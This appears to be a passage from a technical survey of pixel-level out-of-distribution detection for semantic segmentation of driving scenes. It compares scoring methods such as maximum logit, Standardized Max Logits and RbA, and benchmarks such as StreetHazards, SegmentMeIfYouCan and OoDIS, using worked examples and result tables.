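The two dropout methods measure how much predictions differ between runs. Suppose two runs both give a pixel probabilities of 0.5 for "car" and 0.5 for "road". The entropy of the average prediction and the average entropy are both 0.69, so their difference, the mutual information, is 0. If one run instead gives 0.98 and 0.02 and the other gives the reverse, the average prediction is the same but the mutual information is 0.60. In principle, this separates a pixel that is ambiguous between two known classes from one on which the network's predictions are unstable.

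Angus and colleagues trained two segmentation networks, PSPNet and DeepLabV3+, on Cityscapes, a dataset of urban driving scenes. They first checked whether the modifications harmed ordinary segmentation, using the mean intersection over union (mIoU), which compares predicted and true regions for each known class. The unmodified PSPNet had an mIoU of 67.2%, and no modification lowered it by more than 1.6 percentage points. DeepLabV3+ fell from 79.3% to 76.6% with the confidence branch and to 72.5% with dropout. The drop of nearly seven points with dropout is a considerable loss on known classes in exchange for an OOD score, although the paper describes the losses as small.

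### Test images that mix known and unknown pixels

In image classification, researchers can treat one dataset as ID and another as OOD. This doesn't work for pixels, since a street and a living room may both contain people. Angus and colleagues therefore relabelled SUN, which has images of 908 kinds of scene and 3,819 object labels. They kept the labels that also exist in Cityscapes, excluded ambiguous ones such as "wall", which could be indoors or outdoors, from the evaluation, and marked the rest as OOD.

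SUN includes forests and conference rooms, so it poorly represents what a car's camera would see. The other dataset, the India Driving Dataset (IDD), is more realistic and has the Cityscapes classes plus the auto-rickshaw, which serves as the unknown object. But Indian roads and buildings look different from those in Cityscapes, and the average entropy was higher on IDD even for shared classes. To limit the effect of this covariate shift, the evaluation counts only cars as ID and only auto-rickshaws as OOD.

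Both test sets also include Cityscapes images, which brings the ratio of ID to OOD pixels to about 3:1 for SUN and 7.5:1 for IDD. OOD pixels are far more common here than in most driving benchmarks. They all come from SUN or IDD, while many of the ID pixels come from Cityscapes, so a score could perform better by responding to the change of dataset. Angus and colleagues also added two sets of pure noise images, one with independent random pixels and one with smooth blobs of colour.

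Besides AUROC, AUPRC and FPR95, they introduced a metric called MaxIoU. It compares the flagged pixels with the truly unknown ones and takes the best value over all thresholds:

$$\mathrm{MaxIoU}=\max_t \frac{\mathrm{TP}(t)}{\mathrm{TP}(t)+\mathrm{FP}(t)+\mathrm{FN}(t)}$$

TP, FP and FN count the correctly flagged, wrongly flagged and missed items. In the earlier list of ten objects, flagging the top three gives two correct flags, one false alarm and one miss, so the IoU is 2/4. Flagging only the first moose gives 1/3, and flagging everything down to the second moose gives 3/7, so MaxIoU is 50%. Like AUPRC, MaxIoU depends on how common unknown pixels are. Flagging every pixel gives 25% on the SUN mixture and 12% on the IDD mixture. The metric also uses the test labels to choose the threshold, which a deployed system couldn't do.

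All the metrics pool pixels over all images and use 400 evenly spaced thresholds between 0 and 1. This spacing is coarse for softmax probabilities. For example, two pixels with probabilities of 0.999 and 0.9999 fall between the same two thresholds, so they have the same effect on the metrics.

### Which adaptations failed

Angus and colleagues describe how the methods ranked but plot the OOD results as bar charts without exact values. With PSPNet on SUN, Mahalanobis was the best of the three best-known image-level methods, followed by ODIN and then maximum softmax, the same order as on whole images. On IDD, ODIN was the best of the three and Mahalanobis the worst. With DeepLabV3+, mutual information did best on IDD by every metric except FPR95, although it was among the weakest methods with PSPNet.

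The paper concludes that the ranking of methods does not transfer from images to pixels. *Towards Pixel-Level OOD Detection for Semantic Segmentation* (Angus, 2019), a thesis with one new dataset, had concluded a few months earlier that it does. The second dataset may explain the reversal, since the SUN results for the three methods still follow the image ranking. Rankings on whole images also change with the choice of unknowns, as in the CIFAR-10 results for the Mahalanobis score. It is safer to conclude that no ranking holds across datasets and networks.

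Learned confidence is the clearest failure. It beats maximum softmax on images but does worse on pixels with PSPNet. Angus and colleagues found that the confidence branch mostly highlights class boundaries, where segmentation errors are common, which agrees with the calculation above. On a noise image, PSPNet predicts a single class almost everywhere, leaving few boundaries to highlight. The branch did much better with DeepLabV3+, especially on noise, but Angus and colleagues had no explanation for the difference.

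The sum of variances was the worst method on real photographs with PSPNet but nearly the best on random noise, so a test on noise alone would have been misleading. The paper does not explain why the Mahalanobis score performed worse on IDD. Perhaps the features of Indian cars lie far from the Cityscapes means, which makes cars look unfamiliar along with the auto-rickshaws. Tying the means to positions in the image could make this worse.

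Several methods made some of the same errors. In one IDD scene, both networks labelled an auto-rickshaw as a car, with about the same entropy as the real cars around it. A flooded road was also mistaken for an ordinary one, while shadows and distant objects on dry streets scored as unfamiliar. Angus and colleagues suggest that such details affect the scores of individual pixels but would hardly affect a judgement on the whole image.

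The image-level methods originally reached values of about 95% or more, far above any pixel-level result. This gap has several causes, because the original tests also used different networks and much easier images.

### StreetHazards and BDD-Anomaly

Hendrycks and colleagues built two datasets in which unknown objects appear in otherwise ordinary driving scenes. Pasting objects into photographs leaves clues such as hard edges and wrong lighting, which a detector could pick up without recognising that the object is new. To avoid this in StreetHazards, they placed 250 three-dimensional models in the driving simulator CARLA and rendered each scene with the object in it. The models include moose, pirate ships and bathtubs, and some appear at unrealistic sizes or in unlikely places.

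The 5,125 training images come from three simulated towns, the 1,031 validation images from a fourth, and the 1,500 test images from two more. There are 12 known classes.

BDD-Anomaly consists of real photographs from BDD100K. Hendrycks and colleagues chose motorcycles, trains and bicycles as the unknown classes and moved every image that contains one to the test set, leaving 6,280 images for training, 910 for validation and 810 for testing. The training images therefore contain none of these objects, even unlabeled. The unknowns are less varied than in StreetHazards. In BDD100K, about 70% of the objects in these three classes are bicycles and only 1% are trains. Later papers don't always use the same split. *Learning to Generate Training Datasets for Robust Semantic Segmentation* (2023) lists 6,688 training and 361 test images, so results reported on BDD-Anomaly may not be comparable.

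Hendrycks and colleagues proposed using the largest logit at each pixel, without the softmax, to measure familiarity. They compared this maximum logit with five baselines on a PSPNet. The "Background" baseline uses the probability of the background class as the OOD score. The "Autoencoder" baseline uses a separate network's error in reconstructing the image. All values are percentages, averaged over images, with OOD as the positive class.

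| Method | StreetHazards AUROC | StreetHazards AUPRC | StreetHazards FPR95 | BDD-Anomaly AUROC | BDD-Anomaly AUPRC | BDD-Anomaly FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 87.7 | 6.6 | 33.7 | 87.7 | 3.7 | 24.5 |
| Confidence branch | 65.7 | 1.5 | 68.4 | 85.6 | 3.9 | 25.6 |
| Background | 58.6 | 4.5 | 69.0 | 69.7 | 1.1 | 40.1 |
| Dropout variance | 69.9 | 7.5 | 79.4 | 90.8 | 4.3 | 16.6 |
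| Autoencoder | 66.1 | 2.2 | 91.7 | 64.0 | 0.7 | 74.1 |
| Maximum logit | 89.3 | 10.6 | 26.5 | 92.6 | 5.4 | 14.0 |

Maximum logit is best in every column. The confidence branch again does poorly on StreetHazards, which supports the finding of Angus and colleagues. Dropout variance, however, is second on BDD-Anomaly by all three metrics, although essentially the same score did worst on real photographs in the other study. The version here averages the variance over classes instead of summing it, which doesn't change the order of the pixels.

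The background class does badly even though it is supposed to cover everything outside the other classes. On BDD-Anomaly, a random score would achieve an AUPRC of roughly 0.83%, the average share of an image that unknown objects cover. The autoencoder is below that and the background class barely above it, although the paper states that all methods do substantially better than chance.

### When several known classes compete

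Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a network may have low softmax confidence on a familiar object that fits two known classes equally well. Suppose a pixel on a truck has logits of 10 for "truck", 10 for "bus" and 0 for "road", while a pixel on an unknown object has logits of 5, 0 and 0. The maximum softmax probability is 0.50 for the truck and 0.99 for the unknown object, which wrongly scores the truck as more anomalous. The maximum logit is 10 for the truck and 5 for the unknown object, so it ranks them correctly.

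Energy has the same advantage, because negative energy is at least as large as the largest logit and exceeds it by at most $\log K$, which is about 2.5 for the 12 classes of StreetHazards.

Competition between classes matters more when there are many similar ones. On whole images, Hendrycks and colleagues found an average AUROC of 90.1% for maximum softmax and 90.2% for maximum logit with the ten classes of CIFAR-10, compared with 76.0% and 85.8% with the 365 scene classes of Places365. Street segmentation has few classes, so confusion between similar objects is unlikely to fully explain the gains in the table.

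Known classes also compete at object edges, which is why maximum softmax drops there. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the largest logit can stay level there because one class's logit rises as the other's falls. For example, maximum logit doesn't flag a pixel at the edge of a car if the logits for "car" and "road" are both still 10, but it does if both have dropped to 5. The paper offers this only as a possible explanation, and in its example images maximum logit still produces many false alarms at boundaries, though fewer than softmax.

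Angus and colleagues saw highlighted boundaries in all their example images and tried to remove them with standard image filters that shrink and expand regions. The metrics improved by only about 0.001.

### Standardized Max Logits

*Standardized Max Logits* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reports another weakness of maximum logit. The score's usual range differs between predicted classes, so an unknown object that the network labels as road can have a higher maximum logit than a real train. Any single threshold that catches the object then also flags the train.

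Their correction, also called SML, runs the finished network on the training images and records the mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$ of the largest logit over all pixels with predicted class $c$. For a test pixel with largest logit $L$ and predicted class $\hat y$, the score is

$$S=\frac{L-\mu_{\hat y}}{\sigma_{\hat y}}$$

In an invented example, road has a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 1, while train has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2.

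| Pixel | Predicted class | Largest logit | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on the road | Road | 9 | −3.0 |
| Train | Train | 6 | 0.0 |
| Road at the edge of the train | Road | 8.5 | −3.5 |
| Excavator | Train | 7 | +0.5 |

The dog has a higher maximum logit than the train, so it appears more familiar. Standardising reverses their order, and a threshold of −2 then flags the dog and accepts the train. The excavator is still accepted because its logit is high even compared with those of trains. The road pixel at the edge is wrongly flagged, with a standardised score even lower than the dog's.

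Jung and colleagues deal with such pixels in a separate step. They treat a pixel as part of a boundary if a pixel with another predicted class lies within eight steps of it, counted horizontally and vertically. They replace its score with the average of the non-boundary scores in the surrounding 3 × 3 patch. If those neighbours score −0.2, 0.1 and 0.4, the edge pixel gets 0.1 and the false alarm disappears. They do this four times, with a narrower boundary each time, so that the replacement scores spread inwards. Finally, a smoothing filter averages each score with others up to 18 pixels away in each direction to remove isolated outliers.

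They tested the method with a DeepLabV3+ network trained on Cityscapes, using the Fishyscapes Lost & Found validation set, which contains 100 real street images with obstacles. OOD is again the positive class. The last column gives the mIoU on ordinary Cityscapes images after flagging pixels at the threshold for detecting 95% of the obstacle pixels. Without flagging, the mIoU is 80.3%.

| Method | AUROC | AUPRC | FPR95 | mIoU after flagging |
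|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 87.0 | 6.0 | 45.6 | 19.2 |
| Maximum logit | 92.0 | 18.8 | 38.1 | 26.2 |
| SML, standardising only | 96.5 | 27.6 | 15.5 | not reported |
| SML with both local steps | 96.9 | 36.6 | 14.5 | 68.7 |

Standardising accounts for nearly all of the reduction in FPR95, while the local steps mainly improve AUPRC. The last column shows that, at 95% recall, maximum softmax and maximum logit flag so many ordinary pixels that the segmentation becomes useless, whereas SML leaves most of it intact.

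The local steps depend on the standardisation. When Jung and colleagues applied them to plain maximum logit, AUPRC fell by 1.5 percentage points and FPR95 rose by 2.6. Averaging logits across a boundary makes little sense if the same value is normal for one class and unusual for another. This may partly explain why the filters of Angus and colleagues achieved so little, although their test sets also contained a much larger share of unknown pixels, so false alarms at boundaries reduced precision less.

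The gains were smaller on Road Anomaly, a set of 60 web images with animals, rocks and other hazards of very different sizes. FPR95, the share of ordinary pixels wrongly flagged when 95% of unknown pixels are detected, fell from 64.9% with maximum logit to 49.7%, but AUPRC rose only from 24.4% to 25.8%.

SML needs no retraining and adds about 15 milliseconds to the 61 milliseconds the network takes to process a 2048 × 1024 image. But Jung and colleagues warn that the smoothing may erase very small obstacles. The filter samples points six pixels apart and gives the centre about 16% of the weight. An obstacle less than six pixels wide with a score of −5, on a road that scores 0, would therefore score about −0.8 after smoothing, well within the normal range for road.

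Later methods have mostly replaced these scores by training with stand-ins for unknown objects or by classifying whole masks. *On Advantages of Mask Level Recognition for Outlier Aware Segmentation* (Grcić, Šarić and Šegvić, 2023) reports fewer false alarms at class borders with a mask-based score. But mask-based methods can miss small unknown objects, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025).

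## SegmentMeIfYouCan: counting objects as well as pixels

The smoothing step in SML can erase a small obstacle and still improve the pixel metrics, because a few hundred pixels hardly affect a total over a whole test set. SegmentMeIfYouCan, the benchmark that Chan and colleagues released in 2021, also counts objects, so missing a box lowers the score as much as missing a cow. The benchmark includes new images because the existing test sets had other problems.

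### Problems with the earlier test sets

LostAndFound shows small objects on German streets, filmed with the same camera setup as Cityscapes. Its test set has 1,203 frames. Chan and colleagues criticise its labels for marking only the road surface and the objects, for containing mistakes, and for treating children and bicycles as anomalies. Cityscapes includes both, so a network that confidently recognises a child as a person loses points. Chan and colleagues also object that there are only nine types of object in 13 scenes, and that one video supplies 18 nearly identical frames.

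Fishyscapes relabelled a selection of LostAndFound images and kept its test labels private, but it has the same lack of variety. To compensate, it added street scenes with artificial objects, which Chan and colleagues consider unrealistic.

Roads that look like the training data also make some methods appear better than they are. One method in the 2021 comparison, embedding density, measures how common a pixel's features are among Cityscapes images. With OOD as the positive class, it has an AUPRC of 61.7% and an FPR95 of 10.4% on LostAndFound, after Chan and colleagues removed the images with children and bicycles. On their new obstacle images, which include gravel, brick and wet roads, its AUPRC is 0.8% and its FPR95 is 46.4%.

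### Two tasks and their ignored regions

The first task is to find unknown objects anywhere in the image. Its dataset, RoadAnomaly21, consists of varied street photographs from the web. Anything in one of the 19 Cityscapes classes counts as ordinary, and animals or unusual vehicles count as anomalies. The evaluation excludes ambiguous regions and things of little interest on a street, such as background mountains.

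It is sometimes unclear whether an object's class is known (a van might count as a car), so the second task is to detect any obstacle on the road, whether its class is known or not. For RoadObstacle21, the researchers photographed objects such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps on roads in Germany and Switzerland. None of these objects belongs to a Cityscapes class, so in practice the dataset also tests detection of unknown objects. Cracks and leaves count as part of the road, so flagging them is a false alarm. The evaluation ignores everything outside the road.

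| | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | 100 | 327 |
| Types of object | 26 | 31 |
| Labelled components | 262 | 388 |
| Smallest and largest component, in pixels | 122 and 883,319 | 18 and 77,435 |
| Share of pixels ignored | 4% | 61% |

At least three people reviewed each labelled image. The test labels are private, and researchers submit their predictions to a server. Another 85 obstacle images, taken at night or in extreme weather such as snowstorms, are available but do not count towards the main results.

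If the evaluation ignores everything off the road, a method can flag hedges as anomalies without penalty. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) therefore scores its model on LostAndFound twice, once inside the road region and once over the full frame, to show how it behaves off the road.

### A cow and a lost box

Large objects also dominate pixel metrics within a single scene, as the truck did across five images in the earlier example. Suppose a cow covers 9,500 pixels and a box on the road covers 500. A method that detects every cow pixel and no box pixels has a TPR of 95%. If every cow pixel scores above every ordinary pixel, FPR95 is 0% and AUPRC is at least 95%, even if the box scores lower than the road around it. Real size differences are much greater. The largest component in RoadAnomaly21 has 7,240 times as many pixels as the smallest.

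Counting objects requires a mask of flagged pixels. By default, the benchmark creates this mask using the threshold with the best pixel-wise F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Like MaxIoU, this choice relies on the test labels. It also favours thresholds that suit large objects, though the effect seems small. When Chan and colleagues varied the threshold for six methods, the default scored at most 4.1 percentage points lower than the best threshold on the final component score. Researchers can also submit their own masks.

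The benchmark then groups pixels into components. Two pixels belong to the same component if a chain of flagged pixels connects them, where each pixel has eight neighbours. For a true component $k$, let $Q_k$ be the pixels of all predicted components that touch it, and let $r_k$ be the number of those pixels that lie on no true component at all. The adjusted intersection over union is

$$\mathrm{sIoU}(k)=\frac{|k\cap Q_k|}{|k|+r_k}$$

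The adjustment matters when one predicted region covers several objects. For example, a region might cover two sheep of 1,000 pixels each and a 100-pixel gap between them. The ordinary IoU for either sheep is 1,000/2,100, or 0.48. Excluding the other sheep's pixels raises it to 1,000/1,100, or 0.91. Chan and colleagues argue that, for a car, identifying anomalous regions matters more than counting the objects in them. For the same reason, if the predicted mask breaks a cow into five pieces, the cow's score falls only because of the missing pixels between them.

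False alarms need a separate measure, since they may touch no true component at all. For a predicted component $\hat k$, the positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of its pixels that lie on any true component, $K(\hat k)$:

$$\mathrm{PPV}(\hat k)=\frac{|\hat k\cap K(\hat k)|}{|\hat k|}$$

A true component is a hit (TP) if its sIoU exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and otherwise a miss (FN). A predicted component is a false alarm (FP) if its PPV is at most $\tau$. The component F1 combines the three counts:

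$$F_1(\tau)=\frac{2\,\mathrm{TP}(\tau)}{2\,\mathrm{TP}(\tau)+\mathrm{FN}(\tau)+\mathrm{FP}(\tau)}$$

The main component metric is the mean of $F_1(\tau)$ over eleven thresholds: 0.25, 0.30 and so on up to 0.75.

Suppose a method flags two regions in the scene with the cow and the box. One has 8,000 pixels, with 7,000 on the cow and 1,000 on the road. The other is a shadow of 600 pixels.

| Component | Calculation | Value | Result at τ = 0.5 |
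|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | sIoU = 7,000 / (9,500 + 1,000) | 0.67 | Hit |
| Box | sIoU = 0 / 500 | 0 | Miss |
| Flagged region on the cow | PPV = 7,000 / 8,000 | 0.88 | No false alarm |
| Flagged shadow | PPV = 0 / 600 | 0 | False alarm |

With one hit, one miss and one false alarm, $F_1$ is 2/(2 + 1 + 1), or 50%, at each of the nine thresholds up to 0.65. At 0.70 and 0.75 the cow also counts as a miss, and $F_1$ drops to 0. The mean over the eleven thresholds is 41%. The pixel-wise F1 for the same mask is 75%, because the cow accounts for most of the pixels.

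### What the size filter removes

A few stray pixels count as one false alarm, just as a large region does. The benchmark's default procedure therefore deletes predicted components smaller than 500 pixels on RoadAnomaly21 and smaller than 50 on RoadObstacle21. The filter is optional, but the component scores on RoadObstacle21 depend heavily on it. Maximised entropy, the best method on that dataset in 2021, trains the network to spread its probabilities evenly on objects from MS-COCO. Without the filter, the method's false alarms at $\tau=0.5$ rise from 158 to 758, and its mean F1 falls from 54.2% to 30.3%. The effect is largest for an ensemble of networks, which produces 1,511 false alarms on RoadAnomaly21 with the filter and more than 1.5 million without it.

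The filter also deletes correct detections of small objects. On RoadAnomaly21, it would remove a mask that covers 450 of the lost box's 500 pixels and nothing else, so the box would count as a miss even though the mask has an sIoU of 0.9. Chan and colleagues write that they based the limits on the smallest labelled components, but some labelled components are considerably smaller than the limits.

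For these, only a prediction that extends beyond the object's edges can be kept. A 500-pixel region that covers the whole 122-pixel object has an sIoU of 0.24, below even the lowest threshold, so detecting this object on its own can never count as a hit under the default procedure. The 18-pixel obstacle can reach 0.36 with a 50-pixel region, enough for a hit at three of the eleven thresholds.

The filter's drawback is clearest on the Fishyscapes version of LostAndFound, which Chan and colleagues treat as part of the anomaly task. SynBoost, a method that compares the image with a synthetic reconstruction and also uses uncertainty measures, misses 97 of 165 objects at $\tau=0.5$ without the filter and 107 with it. But its false alarms drop from 723 to 62, so its mean F1 improves from 13.3% to 38.0%. Tuning for this metric therefore favors the filter despite the ten additional misses. That tradeoff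 may be less acceptable in driving, since a small component may be a large object that is still far away.

### Where pixel and component rankings diverge

In the original results, maximised entropy ranks first on both new datasets by AUPRC and by mean F1. The order of the other methods often differs between the two metrics. The table shows six of the eleven methods on RoadObstacle21, with misses and false alarms at $\tau=0.5$.

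| Method | AUPRC (%) | Mean sIoU (%) | Misses, of 388 | False alarms | Mean F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding density | 0.8 | 35.6 | 244 | 11,037 | 2.4 |
| ODIN | 21.2 | 20.7 | 312 | 1,079 | 10.0 |
| Image resynthesis | 37.2 | 16.6 | 334 | 773 | 9.5 |
| Road inpainting | 52.6 | 57.6 | 131 | 586 | 40.2 |
| SynBoost | 70.3 | 44.3 | 185 | 363 | 40.4 |
| Maximised entropy | 85.1 | 47.9 | 177 | 158 | 54.2 |

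Road inpainting, the repainting method mentioned earlier, has a much lower AUPRC than SynBoost but practically the same mean F1. It misses fewer obstacles than any other method, though it raises nearly four times as many false alarms as maximised entropy. A developer who cares mostly about missed obstacles might prefer it despite its AUPRC. But judging a method only by the obstacles it finds can also mislead. Embedding density has the worst AUPRC in the comparison and still finds more obstacles than ODIN or image resynthesis, but it raises about 34 false alarms per image.

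On LostAndFound without the children and bicycles, AUPRC and mean F1 rank the methods even more differently. ODIN has a lower AUPRC (51.0%) than the Mahalanobis score (55.0%), image resynthesis (57.1%) and embedding density (61.7%), but a higher mean F1 (38.1%, against 24.6%, 21.5% and 30.8% respectively).

Component results also vary with the kind of object and the road. On the RoadAnomaly21 images that contain only animals, maximised entropy has an AUPRC of 92.2% and a mean F1 of 41.9%. On those that contain only vehicles, such as jet skis and carriages, AUPRC falls to 79.0% and mean F1 to 16.2%. On 30 motorway images from RoadObstacle21, road inpainting has a mean F1 of 78.1% and maximised entropy 35.1%. On 40 images of a cracked road surrounded by snow, road inpainting has 18.4% and maximised entropy 42.5%. The overall ranking of these two methods therefore depends on how many images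 of each surface the dataset contains.

### Published results up to September 2026

*LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) lists results on both datasets as of July 2026, including its own, which the benchmark scored against its private labels. The table shows some of these results, with the best method of 2021 for comparison. All values are percentages.

| Method | RoadAnomaly21 AUPRC | RoadAnomaly21 FPR95 | RoadObstacle21 AUPRC | RoadObstacle21 FPR95 |
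|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximised entropy (2021) | 85.5 | 15.0 | 85.1 | 0.8 |
| PixOOD | 68.9 | 54.3 | 88.9 | 0.3 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 88.7 | 14.6 | 93.3 | 0.2 |
| MultiShiftSeg | 91.9 | 4.9 | 95.3 | 0.07 |
| UNO | 96.3 | 2.0 | 93.2 | 0.2 |
| LARAD | 96.6 | 2.5 | 90.6 | 0.07 |

The pixel metrics have little room left for improvement, especially on obstacles. Even an FPR95 of 0.07% means about 550 false-positive pixels in an image of two million pixels with the usual share of road. Those pixels could form a thin rim around the obstacle or ten separate false obstacles, each just large enough to pass the size filter.

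The comparison by Mu and colleagues has no component metrics, and the component scores in other papers are lower than the pixel scores. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) gives Mask2Anomaly a component F1 of 69.8% on RoadObstacle21, where its AUPRC is 93.3%. On RoadAnomaly21, the best component F1 in that paper is 48.7%, from its own method. This is still low, though well above the 34.5% that maximised entropy scored in 2021. *Objectomaly* (2025), which adjusts scores within the outlines of whole objects, reports a headline component F1 of 83.4% from tests that include both tasks. Delić, Runtas and colleagues claimed a new best result on the obstacle task in *SAFe* (September 2026).

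The ranking of two methods can still reverse when the objects are small. LARAD scores far higher than PixOOD on RoadAnomaly21, but on the Fishyscapes version of LostAndFound its AUPRC is 77.8%, compared with 93.6% for PixOOD. Mu and colleagues attribute the lower score to their method's reliance on scene layout, which makes it less sensitive to very small, isolated obstacles.

### OoDIS: separate objects and boxes

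Component metrics count animals that overlap in an image as one component, so a single predicted region covering all of them gets full credit. A system that has to predict where each animal will walk needs them separated. *OoDIS* (Nekrasov, Zhou et al., 2024) therefore gives every object in the two SegmentMeIfYouCan datasets and in the Fishyscapes version of LostAndFound its own mask and box. The count rose from 388 components to 557 objects on RoadObstacle21, and from 262 to 739 on RoadAnomaly21, where one flock can contain several dozen sheep. The test set has 787 images, including the 85 difficult ones that the main SegmentMeIfYouCan results leave out.

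OoDIS uses the AP of ordinary object detection rather than pixel-wise AP. A method gives each predicted mask or box a confidence, and the prediction is correct if its ordinary IoU with a true object reaches a threshold. Varying the confidence cutoff produces a precision-recall curve, and AP is the area under it, averaged over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. The single region over the two sheep, which had an sIoU of 0.91 for each, has an IoU of only 0.48 with each, so it matches neither. The evaluation includes objects as small as 10 pixels.

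Nekrasov and colleagues tested three methods. U3HS groups uncertain pixels into objects and uses no outlier data in training. Mask2Anomaly and UGainS both train with objects from MS-COCO. UGainS also uses the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general segmentation network, to outline objects. The table shows AP in percent, and the last three columns split the masks by object size.

| Method | Masks | Boxes | Under 1,000 pixels | 1,000 to 10,000 | Over 10,000 |
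|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGainS | 25.19 | 11.14 | 8.50 | 34.43 | 17.41 |
| Mask2Anomaly | 13.73 | 1.24 | 1.32 | 30.29 | 32.19 |
| U3HS | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

Mask2Anomaly nearly matches UGainS on medium objects and does much better on large ones, but it scores lower overall because it finds almost none of the small ones. U3HS often responds to the unknown objects in example images, but its masks are too inaccurate to count as matches. Its code was not public, so Nekrasov and colleagues reimplemented it with help from its developers. U3HS is also only one method, so its poor results are weak evidence about training without outliers in general.

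Boxes are harder to predict accurately than masks because a small error at the edge can move a whole side of the box. Suppose a predicted mask covers a 40 × 40 pixel object exactly, except for a stray line one pixel thick that extends 20 pixels to one side. The mask has an IoU of 99%, but the box around it grows to 60 × 40 and its IoU falls to 67%, too low for six of the ten thresholds. Such errors reduce IoU most for small objects, which may be why UGainS has its lowest box AP, 8.05%, on RoadObstacle21, although it does well there with masks.

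On 21 December 2024, the box leaderboard on CodaLab's *OoDIS* (2024) page had three entries. Mask2Anomaly and UGainS had the same scores as in the paper, and a newer submission led with 36.22%. For masks, Delić and colleagues claim the best result as of September 2026. Their method replaces each connected region of high anomaly scores with masks from SAM3, a later version of SAM. It first takes the mask that fits the region best, then adds others as long as each covers at least 10% of the area still uncovered, so a single region over a flock can be split into masks for several sheep.

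## Scoring whole masks instead of single pixels

Delić and colleagues add object masks after another network has scored the pixels. Other methods start with a segmentation network that predicts whole regions and derive the OOD score from those regions. Most use the Mask2Former network. These methods tend to produce smoother detections with fewer false alarms at class borders, but they can miss an unknown object entirely if the network assigns all of it to a known class. OOD is the positive class in all the results below.

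### A set of masks, each with a class

*Per-Pixel Classification is Not All You Need for Semantic Segmentation* (Cheng, Schwing and Kirillov, 2021) separated dividing an image into regions from classifying each region as a whole, instead of classifying each pixel on its own. *Masked-attention Mask Transformer for Universal Image Segmentation* (Cheng, Misra and colleagues, 2021) developed this design into Mask2Former.

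Mask2Former has a fixed number of learned vectors called queries, 100 by default. Each query passes through several decoder layers, which update it with features from the image. Each layer uses only the features inside the region that the query predicted in the previous layer. Every query $i$ then produces two outputs:

- a mask $m_i$, with a value between 0 and 1 at each pixel, which depends on how well the query matches that pixel's features
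- a probability distribution $p_i$ over the $K$ known classes and an extra "no object" label

During training, a matching step pairs each annotated region with the query that fits it best. The remaining queries learn to output "no object". To label a pixel, the network computes a score for each known class $k$ and chooses the highest:

$$L_k=\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i(k)\,m_i$$

The masks can overlap, and unlike softmax probabilities, their values at a pixel don't have to sum to one. A pixel can therefore lie outside every mask, or only inside masks labelled "no object", in which case all its class scores are close to zero. The network still gives such a pixel a known label, but the low scores show that the pixel doesn't fit any known class well.

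### Rejected by all

Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues (2022), in *RbA*, short for "rejected by all", turn this into an OOD score. They treat each class as a separate yes-or-no decision and estimate the probability of an unknown object as whatever the known classes leave over, $1-\sum_k \tanh(L_k)$. The tanh function keeps each term between 0 and 1. Dropping the constant gives

$$\mathrm{RbA}=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\tanh(L_k)$$

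A value near 0 means that no known class claims the pixel, and lower values mean that it looks familiar.

The queries behave roughly like separate classifiers. When Nayal and colleagues ran a Cityscapes-trained network on BDD100K images, each class had one query that made most of its confident predictions. On Cityscapes, using only that query for a class hardly changed the segmentation of most classes, but it worsened the segmentation of rare ones such as trains and buses.

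In an invented example, a pixel on the edge between a road and a car has a value of 0.5 in each of two masks. The first mask has a probability of 0.96 for "road", the second has 0.90 for "car", and the remaining probability in each goes to "no object". The class scores are 0.5 × 0.96 = 0.48 for road and 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.45 for car. Since tanh(0.48) is 0.45 and tanh(0.45) is 0.42, RbA is −(0.45 + 0.42) = −0.87. The table compares this pixel with two others in the same masks.

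| Pixel | Value in road mask | Value in car mask | Negative of largest class score | RbA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the car | 0 | 0.98 | −0.88 | −0.71 |
| Edge between car and road | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.48 | −0.87 |
| Unknown object | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.18 | −0.27 |

The largest class score makes the edge look much more anomalous than the middle of the car. RbA adds the two scores, so the edge no longer stands out. It even looks more familiar than the middle, because tanh flattens at high values, so two moderate scores can add up to more than one high score.

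Much of the improvement over older methods comes from the network rather than the RbA formula. On Road Anomaly, the largest class score from Mask2Former has an AUPRC of 77.3% and an FPR95 of 16.9%, compared with 24.4% and 64.9% for maximum logit on a per-pixel network. RbA raises AUPRC only to 78.5% but lowers FPR95 to 11.8%. On the Fishyscapes Lost & Found validation images, RbA lowers FPR95 from 22.1% to 10.6%.

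Results also depend heavily on the backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the image. The RbA results above use Swin-B, a transformer. With the convolutional backbone WideResNet38, RbA has an AUPRC of only 21.6% and an FPR95 of 90.0% on Road Anomaly, both worse than those of Standardized Max Logits on a per-pixel network.

Better segmentation of known classes doesn't necessarily improve detection of unknown ones. Nayal and colleagues found that adding decoder layers to Mask2Former improved mask outlines and mIoU on Cityscapes, but made class predictions less reliable and lowered AUPRC on Road Anomaly. They therefore use one decoder layer instead of the usual nine.

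### Combining mask values and class probabilities

Grcić and colleagues compared four ways to compute an OOD score from the same Mask2Former outputs. The table gives AUPRC in percent on the validation images of Fishyscapes Lost & Found and Fishyscapes Static, the latter of which contains Cityscapes scenes with pasted objects. Each mask-level score is the negative of the quantity described.

| Score | Quantity at each pixel | Lost & Found | Static |
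|---|---|---|---|
| Per-pixel network | Best of four standard scores | 4.1 | 16.4 |
| AM | Largest mask value | 30.9 | 30.2 |
| AHM | Top class probability of the strongest mask | 3.5 | 44.4 |
| AEM | Largest class score | 51.2 | 86.2 |
| EAM | Top class probability of each mask, weighted by mask value and summed | 52.0 | 87.3 |

AM does not use information about whether a mask has a clear class, and AHM does not use how strongly a pixel belongs to the mask. Under AHM, a pixel that barely belongs to a mask confidently classified as road therefore gets the same score as a pixel in the middle of the road. AEM and EAM use both kinds of information and perform much better.

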